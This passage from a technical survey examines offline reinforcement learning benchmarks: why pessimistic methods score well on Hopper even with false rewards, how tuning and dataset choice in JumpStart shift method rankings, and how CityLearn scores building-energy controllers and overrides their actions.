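|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
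| Medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 98.9 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |

On the medium data, ATAC did better with no reward information than with the correct reward. On the expert data, the reward made no difference, as one would expect where copying the expert is enough. The correct reward gave clearly better results only on medium-replay.

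Behind these results lies the combination described earlier, of pessimism with recordings that end at a fall. Li and colleagues show that pessimism roughly amounts to solving a constrained problem. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the data, right or wrong, and let $c(s,a)$ equal 1 for any state and action outside the data and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}^{\pi} \le 0,$$

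where $V$ is the expected discounted sum over an episode. Since $c$ is never negative, the constraint requires the policy to stay within the data for good. If every reward is zero, all policies tie on the objective and only the constraint is left. Li and colleagues call the resulting behaviour a survival instinct. BC lacks it, because BC imitates one step at a time and will copy an action that leads to a fall 20 steps later.

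The data must also have a helpful bias, so that a policy that stays within the data does something useful. In the Hopper medium data, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The data consist almost entirely of hopping, so any policy that stays within them for 1,000 steps has to keep hopping.

Li and colleagues illustrate the combination with a small grid in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Episodes ended early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic method learned to reach the key even when trained with zero, random or negated rewards, while BC, trained on the same imperfect routes, failed.

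The episode lengths support the explanation. The policy that recorded the medium data hopped at about 2.1 metres per second and fell after 457 steps on average. With zero rewards, ATAC hopped at about 2.0 metres per second and lasted 999.7 steps, so it had in effect kept the recorded speed and stopped falling. With the true reward and otherwise the same data, it hopped at about 2.4 metres per second and lasted 840 steps. (The speeds follow from the scores and lengths, because each step earns one point plus the forward speed.) ATAC learned to go faster from the true reward, but it lost more points by falling earlier than it gained from the extra speed.

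HalfCheetah is a useful control because it has no fall rule, so every episode lasts 1,000 steps regardless of quality. On its medium data, ATAC scored 51.2 with the true reward and between 41.4 and 43.1 with the false ones, about the same as BC's 42.2. With no length bias in the data, pessimism alone led ATAC to imitate the recorded behavior.

### How the experiment was set up

In the datasets with false rewards, Li and colleagues removed every transition in which the robot falls, which affects how far the results can be trusted. Negated rewards show why the removal was necessary. Suppose each recorded step has a reward of −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The expected return from hopping forever is then $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$. If the data contain falls, falling at once ends the penalties with a return of about −1, and a good learner should do just that. With the falls removed, falling leads outside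 the data, where ATAC's program allows value estimates as low as −200, so hopping forever can look better. Logs from a real machine usually include its failures, so an engineer would have to remove them deliberately to get the same effect.

Removing the falls also accounts for much of the surprise on the random data. With the true reward, ATAC scored 5.6 when the falls were left in and 18.8 when they were removed. Given the variation between seeds, 18.8 is too close to its score of 22.6 with zero rewards to tell apart, so the gap between 5.6 and 22.6 is weak evidence that the true reward did harm. Removing the falls severely hurt IQL and CQL. On the expert data, CQL's score with the correct reward dropped from 101.2 to 0.6, so its score of 0.7 with zero rewards can't be used to judge the effect of false rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that value estimates become unstable when the data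 don't mark where episodes end.

Finally, they chose the strength of the pessimism separately for each dataset and false reward, by running two seeds per setting and comparing the true scores. The true reward therefore influenced the choice of settings, even though the policies weren't trained on it. Two seeds were also too few to choose reliably. For PSPI, a pessimistic method closely related to ATAC, the setting chosen for random rewards on medium-expert data averaged 101.1 during tuning but 58.8 over the ten new seeds.

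Even so, the main result on the medium data holds. The control with falls removed scored 88.1, and all three false rewards scored above 91.

### A flaw in the benchmark or a protection for the user

For benchmarks, the experiment means that a high Hopper score is poor evidence that a method can learn from rewards. On the medium data, for example, IQL scored 57.4 with the true reward, 53.1 with every reward set to zero and 63.0 with the reward negated, all fairly close to BC's 53.3. A researcher who saw only the 57.4 might conclude that IQL had improved slightly on BC by learning from the reward.

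Li and colleagues propose a measure of how much a dataset leads to good performance even when the rewards are false. They divide the best attainable return, $\hat J^*$, by the gap between $\hat J^*$ and the worst return from training with false rewards. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for medium and 10 for medium-expert, but only 1.9 for medium-replay. The value for expert is infinite because even the worst score with false rewards exceeds 100. By this measure, scores on medium-replay are the most informative among the four Hopper datasets that contain good hopping.

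The more hopeful reading is that a sufficiently pessimistic method will, with high probability, keep to safe states whatever the reward, provided that every recorded state is safe and some policy can stay among the recorded states. People often write poor reward functions, and they would still get a controller that avoids disaster. Li and colleagues argue that this suits fields such as medicine, where nobody should collect examples of harm just to teach a program to avoid it.

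Li and colleagues tried the idea on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, in which a simulated point or car carries out tasks while a cost signal counts violations. They deleted every transition with a cost and ran ATAC on the rest, with no other safety mechanism. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets. The best specialised safety method for each dataset did so on seven, even though those methods were given the full data and the limit. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, however, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they again report results for the best settings found.

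In Hopper, such safety may be worth little on its own. PSPI, trained on medium-replay data with negated rewards, stayed up for all 1,000 steps in every test episode and scored 31.0, the score for standing still. ATAC did much the same on the random data, where it averaged 959 steps and gained almost no ground. Staying up that long is remarkable, since episodes in the random data last 22 steps on average, but both policies are useless as controllers.

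The protection also depends on how people collected the data. A heating log has 24 decisions every day, so, as with HalfCheetah, its length doesn't show whether the day went well or badly. If the log contains the habits of a wasteful household, pessimism will preserve them, and Li and colleagues point out that relabelling the data with a better reward cannot easily undo this bias. They also question the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible. Variety gives a method more behaviour to choose from, which helps if the reward is good, but with a bad reward it also gives the method more ways to survive while doing the wrong thing.

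The two readings are compatible. An engineer may welcome a dataset that leads to sensible behaviour under almost any reward, but a researcher who wants to know which method learns best from rewards should avoid it.

### Little room left on Hopper

By 2023 the Hopper tasks did little to separate good methods. Among the five methods that Li and colleagues trained with the correct reward, the best scored 94.5 on medium, 101.5 on medium-replay, 109.2 on medium-expert and 111.1 on expert. BC scored 110.6 on the expert data, so reinforcement learning added at most half a point there. A two-point gain by a new method on such datasets is smaller than the drop that an unlucky seed can cause.

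The best of the five scored only 11.5 on the random data, although standing still would score 31. ATAC came close to 31 with the same records after the falls were removed and the reward was negated. The low scores show that current methods do badly with the data, but the dataset is still not a good test of hopping, because the network with random weights that produced it never hops.

Later benchmarks changed the tasks instead of adding more Hopper data. D5RL, from 2024, simulates real robots, includes data from people steering them by remote control, and tests how well a policy improves with practice after offline training. OGBench, released the same year, requires one policy to learn to reach many goals, so a method cannot succeed by repeating a single recorded gait.

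## JumpStart: whether rankings survive tuning and a change of datasets

When good methods score only a few points apart, as they do on Hopper, their ranking can depend on which settings the researchers tried and which datasets they chose. Omi and colleagues measured both effects in the JumpStart study of September 2026. They trained 162,864 policies with ten methods on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of graphics-processor time. Half of the datasets come from Minari and cover continuous control: walking robots (including three Hopper datasets), a robot hand, a kitchen and mazes. The other half come from Atari video games, where the policy picks from a short list of joystick moves.

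### The methods and their settings

The ten methods include BC, CQL, IQL and ReBRAC. BCP is BC trained only on the higher-return episodes. BCQ, from Fujimoto and colleagues' paper on extrapolation error, considers only actions that resemble recorded ones. Decision Transformer predicts the next action from recent history and a return the user specifies. The other three methods imitate demonstrations. ACT predicts a short series of actions at once, VQ-BeT can copy several distinct ways of doing the same task, and Diffusion Policy gradually turns random noise into a series of actions. The study includes no model-based method, and it tested only BC, BCP, BCQ, CQL and Decision Transformer on Atari.

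For most pairs of method and dataset, Omi and colleagues tried about 200 combinations of settings. Their search program chose some at random and others close to combinations that had already done well. They ran each resulting policy for 100 episodes in the simulator. A method's score on a dataset is the average over the best-scoring quarter of its combinations, or about 50.

Simulator runs therefore determined which settings counted toward the score. Testing the settings for one method on one dataset took about 20,000 episodes, which would last about 55 years in the heating example, where an episode is a day. Averaging the best quarter of settings gives a lower score than reporting the single best policy, but that quarter can be identified only after the tests. The scores show what a method can achieve with test access that the operator of a real system doesn't have.

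The top-quarter average also favours methods that are easy to tune. If one method scores 120 with a tenth of its settings and 40 with the rest, and another scores 90 with half of its settings, their top-quarter averages are 72 and 90, even though the first method's best policy is better. The ranges researchers search therefore affect the result. ACT had six hyperparameters to tune, two of which could take only two values. ReBRAC had nine, including two penalty weights that ranged from 0.00001 to 1. Omi and colleagues checked that the best settings didn't cluster at the edges of the ranges, which would have meant that the ranges were too narrow. That check does not measure how much a wide range lowers the top-quarter average.

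### What a score of 100 means

Unlike D4RL's fixed expert, JumpStart's is the average return of each dataset, even when a half-trained policy produced the data, so a score of 100 means only that the learned policy matched its data. (Omi and colleagues print scores as fractions, here multiplied by 100.)

Scores on different datasets therefore don't share a scale, even for the same robot. Suppose a random policy returns 0 and a learned policy returns 2,900. If the dataset's average return is 1,500, the learned policy scores 193, but if the average is 3,500, it scores 83. The three Hopper datasets (simple, medium and expert) come from a SAC agent after 1, 4 and 25 million training steps. The table gives the scores on two of them.

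| Method | Hopper simple | Hopper medium |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 192.7 | 126.9 |
| IQL | 193.6 | 126.7 |
| BCP | 194.0 | 125.5 |
| BC | 193.5 | 124.9 |
| VQ-BeT | 186.0 | 124.3 |
| CQL | 121.5 | 123.8 |
| BCQ | 181.9 | 122.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 192.9 | 119.9 |
| Diffusion Policy | 115.4 | 106.8 |
| ReBRAC | 192.1 | 104.6 |

On the expert data, ACT scored 95.0, Decision Transformer 83.1, BCP 81.6 and BCQ 64.4. All four did worse than the policy that made the recordings, even after tuning in the simulator.

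Hopper again does little to separate good methods. Six of the ten score within 2 points of each other on the simple data, including plain BC. Surprisingly, BC nearly doubles the average score of its data, even though it only copies. This may be because the search included deterministic BC policies, which leave out any noise in the recorded actions, and because testing in the simulator selected the copies that happened to hop best. ReBRAC's last place on the medium data is just as surprising, because it did well on D4RL's Hopper. Its score on the medium data also has the largest uncertainty, at ±6.3 points.

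### Two averages that can disagree

Ranking methods over many datasets requires combining their scores into one number. The plain mean works badly here because a single dataset can shift it too much. On one dataset, where a cart balances a pole, BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC each scored 1,113, because the data came from a policy with only 10,000 steps of training, while ACT scored 150. In a mean over the 28 datasets of that group, this one task would put IQL 34 points further ahead of ACT. The median has the opposite problem, since a method can score zero on nearly half of the tasks without changing it.

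Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended two alternatives, and Omi and colleagues use both. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(100 - x_i,\, 0),$$

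where $x_i$ is the score on dataset $i$. A high IQM and a small gap are good. Suppose two methods have these scores on four datasets:

| Method | Scores | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 90, 100, 110 | 95 | 25 |
| B | 70, 80, 90, 100 | 85 | 15 |

Method A has the better IQM, which leaves out its failure on the first dataset, while Method B has the better gap, which includes that failure in full and excludes A's 10 points above the target. Someone who has a single machine and cannot risk a failure has reason to prefer B. Neither metric shows whether a policy does well in most episodes and badly in a few, because each score is already an average over episodes.

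Because the optimality gap uses the data average as its target, it also doesn't measure improvement on the data, which is the main reason to use reinforcement learning instead of copying. Li and colleagues measured 26.7 for BC and 101.5 for ATAC on D4RL's medium-replay Hopper data, which average 15.0 on D4RL's scale. If the data average is set to 100, these scores become 178 and 677, so both methods have a gap of zero.

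### How certain an aggregate is

Agarwal and colleagues mainly studied how much these aggregates vary across repeated training runs. They trained five online methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games with little data. Papers on that benchmark mostly used 3 or 5 runs. To see how much results from so few runs vary, the team repeatedly drew a few of the 100 runs and computed the median score. The medians varied so much that one method that looked worse than another in the published figures was probably better. Reliably detecting a 25 percent difference between two methods took about 25 runs with the median, and detecting a 10 percent difference took about 100. With the IQM, far fewer runs were enough.

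They recommend publishing an interval with each aggregate. Thousands of times, a program redraws the runs within each task at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the aggregate. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the results. When they applied this to published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, most methods did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. These were all online methods, but the same calculation applies to offline scores.

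### No method leads everywhere

ACT came first overall across the 57 continuous-control datasets on both measures, and BCP came first on Atari. The leader changed from one group of tasks to the next, and the table compares each group's leader with plain BC.

| Group | Datasets | Highest IQM | BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with a four-legged robot | 6 | ACT, 87.8 | 22.2 |
| Robot hand | 12 | Decision Transformer, 74.7 | 57.3 |
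| Kitchen | 3 | ACT, 212.9 | 173.5 |
| Mazes with a simple point | 8 | BCQ, 28.3 | 18.8 |
| Atari | 52 | BCP, 98.6 | 95.3 |

The remaining group has 28 datasets of walking robots and other simple machines, including Hopper. On these, IQL had the highest IQM and ACT had the smallest gap. BC's IQM of 102.0 was 1.5 points below ACT's, and the uncertainty on each figure was at least 3 points. A ranking on this group alone would be little help in choosing a method for a maze.

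CQL came last in continuous control but third of five on Atari. Omi and colleagues suspected a fault in their own code, so they also ran the original program and got similar results. In an earlier comparison, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) also got poor results when they tried to reproduce CQL's published scores on D4RL's six robot mazes. The published scores totaled 303.6, but theirs totaled 89.0, even after a careful search over settings. On D4RL's walking robots, however, their improved version of CQL beat every other method they tested.

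Kang and colleagues also compared eight methods on D4RL and on RL Unplugged, a collection sampled from the whole learning history of online agents. SAC, which has no constraint keeping it close to the recorded data, scored 1.6 on D4RL's Hopper medium data. On RL Unplugged it came second, well ahead of CQL. This is probably because an agent's full history contains many alternative actions, so fewer overestimates go uncorrected, and heavy pessimism only stops a method from using the rare good episodes.

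In a third comparison, *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) ran ten methods on nine D4RL datasets and again found no consistent winner. ReBRAC led on five datasets for at least some amount of testing, and IQL led on four. The three model-based methods, including MOPO, never beat BC on the datasets that didn't involve walking robots. Their inventors had originally tested them only on simulated robots like Hopper.

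IQL is a reasonable but risky first choice. It does well in all three comparisons, but Kang and colleagues found it highly sensitive to how it is programmed, and Omi and colleagues found it much less competitive on data from people.

### What tuning and programming details change

To measure the effect of tuning, Omi and colleagues also ran the original code for five methods, with the published settings or those for the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets common to both sets of runs, BCQ beat IQL with the published settings, but after tuning IQL beat BCQ on both the IQM and the optimality gap. Tuning is probably not the only cause, because the tuned versions mostly used different code and their scores came from the best quarter of settings, while the original code was run with three seeds and no selection. Still, the comparison shows that running published settings on new data can produce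 the wrong ranking.

The study also found BC more competitive than its reputation suggests. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022) had presented a library that puts each offline method in a single file, so that details affecting performance are easy to see, and had reported results on D4RL. Omi and colleagues report that BC often comes last in such comparisons, but that after tuning it ranks in the middle on continuous control and second on Atari.

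The choice of data probably contributed to this. BC does poorly on D4RL's medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, which mix good and bad behaviour. The Minari datasets for walking robots avoid such mixtures because each comes from one stage of training. A target equal to the data average also helps BC. The result supports tuning BC properly before claiming to beat it, but it is weak evidence that BC would be enough on a mixed log from a real plant.

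Programming details can matter as much as the idea behind a method. Kang and colleagues varied 20 such details in CQL, IQL and CRR. CRR, like IQL, copies good recorded actions more strongly than bad ones. Over nine D4RL walking datasets, CRR's total score rose from 525.2 to 702.3, moving it from far behind IQL (692.4) to slightly ahead. Most of the gain came from adding a second critic and rescaling the signals inside the networks, neither of which is specific to CRR. Removing reward rescaling cut IQL's total by 17 percent, but adding it made CQL and CRR worse.

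The choice of stopping point had a similar effect. TD3+BC totalled 737.8 on these datasets when Kang and colleagues counted its best result, but 597.7 when they averaged its results over the last part of training, an average difference of nearly 16 points per dataset.

### How many trials, and how many seeds

In continuous control, Omi and colleagues found that the first 25 to 50 trials gave most of the improvement in the best score, but the ranking of the methods was still changing after the scores had levelled off. On Atari, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. They suggest 25 to 50 trials as a compromise. Because they compared each ranking with the one after all 200 trials, agreement at 200 is perfect by definition, and the study can't show whether 200 trials are enough.

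Many papers train one combination of settings with several seeds. This measures how much scores vary between training runs, but not how much they vary between settings. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92 percent of 731 method-dataset pairs, or 83 percent after removing outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Seeds therefore matter most when the settings are well tuned, which is also when researchers compare leading methods.

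To check the top-quarter averages, Omi and colleagues trained a near-best setting for each pair with five new seeds and compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of method pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. It was 0.94 for the IQM and 0.83 for the optimality gap, equivalent to one and three reversed pairs among nine methods. The ranking is therefore stable when training is repeated on the same datasets with settings already chosen using the simulator.

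### The choice of datasets

The ranking was less stable when the datasets changed. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of the continuous-control datasets at each of four sizes and looked for subsets with a different winner on both measures.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the share fell to about 10 percent. The original Decision Transformer paper used 12 pairs of environment and dataset for continuous control, and a suite of that size would produce a different winner about a quarter of the time by chance alone. A researcher could also choose datasets to favor a particular algorithm, since some of the random subsets of 10 to 12 datasets put ACT, BCQ or Decision Transformer clearly first.

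These percentages probably understate the problem for a new machine, whose data are not in the suite. A subset of 20 contains more than a third of the 57 datasets it is compared with, and this overlap alone makes their rankings agree more.

The source of the data may matter too. Omi and colleagues sorted the 57 datasets by whether they came from people, trained agents, hand-written controllers, copies made with BC, or a planner combined with a trained agent. Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings from two such groups averaged about 0.17, which means they agreed on the order of about 26 of the 45 pairs formed by the ten methods. Rankings in random order would agree on 22 or 23. But when the datasets were grouped at random into the same sizes, the rankings still agreed on only about 28 pairs. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the small size of the groups, several of which contain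 fewer than ten datasets, and the source of the data adds a little more. Whatever the cause, a ranking based on data from trained agents is a poor guide for a plant whose log comes from people or an old controller.

### Testing as a cost

Jackson and colleagues object that most papers on offline learning test many policies in the simulator and deploy the best, without saying so. They distinguish this from training one policy and deploying it untested, and from two arrangements in which learning continues after deployment, either by switching between several trained policies or by training one further. Scores from papers that test different numbers of policies are not comparable, because each score depends partly on the amount of testing.

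Their remedy is to count the test episodes. For each method, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn from a range fixed in advance, and recorded many episodes of each policy. They then simulated an operator who has eight of these policies and a limited number of test episodes. A standard rule chose which policy to try next, favouring those that had done well or had been tried only a few times. After each episode, they noted the true average of the policy that looked best so far. The resulting curve shows how good a policy the operator would have after 1, 10 or 100 test episodes.

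On the Hopper medium data, some of ReBRAC's curves dipped, meaning that more testing led at first to a worse choice. The dips came from a cluster of policies that Jackson and colleagues call distractors, which have mediocre averages but whose best episodes beat those of steadier and better policies. Suppose a steady policy returns 90 in every episode, and a distractor returns 110 in three episodes out of ten and 50 in the others, for an average of 68. After one episode of each, the operator prefers the distractor with a probability of 30 percent. With five distractors among the candidates, the chance that at least one of them returns 110 is 83 percent. Only repeated tests of the same policy reveal the bad episodes. JumpStart largely avoids this problem by running 100 episodes per policy, which few operators could do.

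Omi and colleagues also tested default settings that an operator could use without any trials on the target system. They set each default to the median value among the best tenth of trials on other tasks. On 25 tasks left out of this calculation, these defaults reached an IQM of 70, compared with 47 for the defaults of a widely used library and 93 for full tuning on the target task. They thus recovered half of the benefit of tuning, but a score of 70 still means a return below the average of the recorded data. On tasks like these, an operator would typically do better to keep whatever produced that data than to deploy such a policy untested.

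JumpStart also trained a program to suggest three methods based on facts about the dataset, such as its source and the length of its episodes. Each test used a family of tasks that was left out of the program's training data. The program's suggestions included the best method on 63 percent of the datasets, while the three methods that ranked highest overall included it on 47 percent. On average, the best of the program's three suggestions scored 3 points below the best method, compared with 9 points for the best of the three overall leaders. To get this benefit, however, an operator has to run all three policies and keep the best one, and each policy needs settings as good as the ones JumpStart found with its simulators.

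## CityLearn: what the building-energy simulator measures and what it overrides

CityLearn, which simulates groups of buildings, scores policies relative to a rule-based controller. This is closer to a comparison with the policy already in use than D4RL's normalised score is. In CityLearn's first version, a backup controller overrides any action that would leave a building short of cooling or hot water, so a policy can score well or badly without affecting the people indoors.

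Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues (2020) present the CityLearn simulator as a shared test for demand response, the shifting or reducing of electricity use to help the grid. They cite estimates that demand response could cut peak demand by 7 to 27 percent, depending on the region. Policies in CityLearn learn by acting in the simulator, and NeoRL adds datasets recorded from it for offline methods.

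### Choosing when to store energy

Each example group in the 2020 paper has nine buildings: an office, a fast-food restaurant, two retail buildings and five blocks of flats. Each building has a heat pump, and most have an electric water heater. Tanks hold chilled water for cooling and hot water for the taps, and batteries can hold electricity. Every hour, the policy sets how much energy to put into or take out of each tank and battery.

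Suppose a policy chills water at 3 a.m. for use at 3 p.m. The building gets the same cooling, but its electricity demand moves to an hour when the grid has spare capacity. The building may also use less electricity, because a heat pump cools more efficiently when the air outside is cool. With typical values in CityLearn's formula, 1 kWh of cooling takes about 0.31 kWh of electricity when it is 30 °C outside and 0.17 kWh when it is 20 °C, not counting losses in the storage tank.

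The policy observes the month, the hour, the type of day, and the outdoor temperature, humidity and sunlight. It also receives weather forecasts for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. For each building it can observe the indoor temperature, the electricity used by appliances, the output of the solar panels, the net electricity consumption and how full each energy store is. Each action is a number between −1 and 1 that sets the fraction of a store's capacity to add or remove. An episode lasts a year by default, which is 8,760 hourly decisions. One policy can control the whole group, or each building can have its own.

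Hopper has a fixed reward, but CityLearn's users write their own, usually as a function of net electricity consumption. Returns from two CityLearn papers may therefore measure different things. CityLearn provides a separate set of indicators for comparisons.

### A score relative to fixed rules

The usual score averages five indicators, all of which depend on the group's total electricity use in each hour, with any hour of net export set to zero. Suppose a day has only four hours. The group uses 2, 4, 10 and 4 kWh under the rule-based controller, and 4, 5, 7 and 5 kWh under a learned policy.

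| Indicator | How to compute it | Rule-based | Learned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramping | Sum of the changes from hour to hour, ignoring signs | 14 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 1 minus load factor | 1 minus the average use divided by the highest use | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average daily peak | Average of each day's highest hour | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Peak demand | Highest hour of the whole period | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
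| Net consumption | Total use | 20 | 21 | 1.05 |

The five ratios average 0.66, so the learned policy scores 34 percent better than the rule-based controller, although it uses 5 percent more electricity. This can happen because four of the indicators measure the shape of the demand and only one measures its total. The two peak indicators are equal here because the example covers a single day. Over a year, one averages 365 daily peaks while the other depends on a single hour.

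A score below 1 means that the policy did better than the rules. That is useful to an operator if the rules are well written and resemble the policy already in use, because careless rules make every learned policy look good.

### The CityLearn Challenge 2020

In the first CityLearn Challenge, teams used reinforcement learning to control four groups of nine buildings, each group in a different climate zone. The buildings had no batteries, and the policies could not observe net electricity consumption, although every indicator depends on it. The teams trained on one public dataset. The organisers scored the submitted policies on a second dataset for a public leaderboard and on a third for the final ranking, so a team could not win just by tuning its policy to the leaderboard.

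Four teams took part. The table averages each indicator over the four climate zones, and lower values are better.

| Team | Ramping | 1 minus load factor | Daily peak | Peak demand | Net consumption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pikapika | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.879 |
| ProtoBuds | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.967 |
| Learned City | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.028 |
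| EoRL | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.068 |

Two of the four teams did worse than the rule-based controller. All four reduced ramping, which accounts for just over half of the winner's 12 percent improvement and all of the second-placed team's. The second-placed team's other four indicators average 1.007, slightly worse than the rule-based controller's 1. Three teams raised the highest peak of the period, which matters most to a grid operator because its cables have to carry that load.

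Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues do not describe the teams' methods, so the ranking can't guide a choice of algorithm. They also don't say whether the third dataset contained new buildings or new data for the same ones, so the results show that one policy kept its advantage on unseen data, but not that it would in an unfamiliar building.

### What the backup controller overrides

The first version can guarantee comfort because no action changes the indoor temperature. Its users simulate each building in advance, typically with EnergyPlus, a detailed building-physics simulator, and save the hourly demand for cooling and hot water in a file. During an episode, CityLearn reads this demand from the file, along with the indoor temperature that the policy observes.

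The backup controller makes sure that every building receives the energy listed in the file. If the policy asks to change the energy in a tank by $x$, the backup controller applies

$$\max\{\min\{x,\; Q_{\max} - Q_{\text{dem}}\},\; -Q_{\text{dem}}\},$$

where $Q_{\text{dem}}$ is the building's demand in that hour and $Q_{\max}$ is the most the heat pump can produce. The inner limit lets the tank charge only with what the heat pump has left after meeting the demand. The outer limit stops the tank from releasing more than the building needs.

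For example, a building might have a highest hourly cooling demand of 20 kWh and a tank three times that size, or 60 kWh. In a mild hour, the building needs 5 kWh and the policy's action is to discharge 20 kWh from the tank. The formula gives $\max\{\min\{-20, 15\}, -5\} = -5$, so the tank releases 5 kWh and the heat pump stays off. If the action is instead to charge the tank by 20 kWh, the heat pump produces its maximum of 20 kWh, of which 5 go to the building and 15 to the tank. If the tank is empty, the heat pump supplies all 5 kWh, because CityLearn makes it large enough to meet the highest demand in the file.

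A bad action can therefore raise the peak or waste electricity, but it cannot leave a building too hot or without hot water. If a policy set every tank to discharge every hour, the tanks would soon run empty and stay empty. The heat pumps and heaters would then meet all the demand as it arose, as they would in buildings without tanks. This would worsen the score without affecting the tenants. In Hopper, a policy that repeated one action regardless of the state would probably make the robot fall over.

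The override also makes CityLearn a milder test of extrapolation error. When demand is 5 kWh, the backup controller caps requests to discharge 6, 10 or 20 kWh at 5 kWh. An offline method that requests 20 kWh because it greatly overestimates the value of doing so therefore does no more harm than one that requests 6 kWh, though it can still empty the tank at the wrong hour.

Batteries have no such limit based on demand. A battery that releases more than its building needs sends the rest to the neighbours or the grid.

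### Version 2: temperature, occupants and power cuts

Fixed demand rules out one of the simplest ways to help the grid, which is to cool a building early or let it run slightly warm for an hour. Nweye and Nagy (2024) identify this as a limitation of the first release in *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings*. The second version, described in full by Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues (2024) in *CityLearn v2*, lets a policy set the heat pump's power directly, so a policy that sets it too low now leaves the rooms uncomfortable.

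A neural network predicts the indoor temperature from recent temperatures, the heating or cooling supplied, the weather, the number of people inside and the time. Its training data come from EnergyPlus runs in which the building received varying shares of the energy it needed. Training the network for one building takes about five minutes. But a policy can exploit the network's errors, as it can with the learned models in MOPO.

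When temperature is included, comfort and electricity use can conflict. In one test, a SAC policy cooled a house in Austin, Texas, for 17 summer days. Its reward penalised any deviation from the target temperature and multiplied the penalty by a chosen weight when the house was too cold, because overcooling also wastes power. Discomfort is the sum of hourly deviations from the target.

| Weight on overcooling | Discomfort (degree-hours) | Electricity (kWh) |
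|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201.8 | 384.8 |
| 3 | 195.7 | 373.0 |
| 6 | 315.9 | 352.5 |
| 12 | 399.6 | 338.1 |

A weight of 3 improved both measures slightly. A weight of 12 cut electricity use by 12 percent but raised average discomfort from about half a degree per hour to one degree. None of the first version's five indicators includes discomfort, so ranking policies by net consumption alone would put the least comfortable one first.

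In the other tests, learned policies didn't always beat simple rules. SAC reduced the cost of electricity by up to 6.7 percent compared with a rule-based controller, but rules tuned to the peak hours did 2.6 percent better than SAC on the average daily peak. Results also varied by location. In simulated neighbourhoods with solar panels and batteries, policies trained with the same reward cut daily peaks by 8 percent in California and 42 percent in Texas, but did not learn to shift the load in Vermont.

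Version 2 can also simulate occupants who change the thermostat. A logistic model, fitted to data from real thermostats in Quebec, gives the probability of a change at each indoor temperature. In a test with ten simulated homes in Montreal, the system lowered the target temperature by 1.1 °C for three or four hours at a time to reduce strain on the grid. Electricity use in those hours fell by about 17 percent, even though some occupants turned the heating back up. Real people may be less predictable than these occupants, because the method keeps only homes where thermostat changes correlate with the indoor temperature. An earlier case study that Nweye and colleagues cite found that, for 7 of 20 occupants, raising the target temperature had no relation to any environmental variable.

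CityLearn simulates power cuts with a random model based on the local grid's reliability figures. If the average customer has two cuts a year, each day has a $2/365$, or 0.55 percent, chance of a cut. The starting hour is random, and the length follows an exponential distribution. During a cut, a building can use only its solar panels and stored energy. Every day has the same chance of a cut, although real cuts are more likely during heat waves and winter storms, when buildings most need power. Users can test cuts during such weather by entering their own schedule.

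Nweye and colleagues recommend CityLearn for quick comparisons between controllers and more detailed simulators for absolute energy and cost figures. They say that CityLearn still needs validation in real districts. They add that a building's current demand for heating, cooling and hot water is much harder to measure than its electricity use. The backup controller in the first version of CityLearn depends on these demand figures and reads them from a file without error. An engineer who wanted the same protection in a real building would have to measure or estimate them.

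### AutoB2G: what happens to the voltage

CityLearn version 2 has no model of the grid. Except during a power cut, a building can draw any amount of power without affecting its neighbours. On a real street, heavy use lowers the voltage along the cable, and equipment can malfunction if the voltage falls too far. *AutoB2G* (Zhang, Sethuvenkatraman and colleagues, 2026) connected version 2 to programs that calculate these voltages.

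They placed eight buildings on a model of an Australian low-voltage network and compared six forms of control. Two used SAC, and two used proximal policy optimization (PPO), another online method, which limits how much each update changes the policy. SAC and PPO were each trained with two rewards, one that covered only the buildings and one that also penalised voltage deviations. The violation rate is the share of voltage readings outside a permitted range, which the paper does not state. The results for SAC and PPO are averages over three seeds.

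| Controller | Voltage violations | Electricity use, no control = 100 | Degrees above target | Degrees below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 35.2% | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
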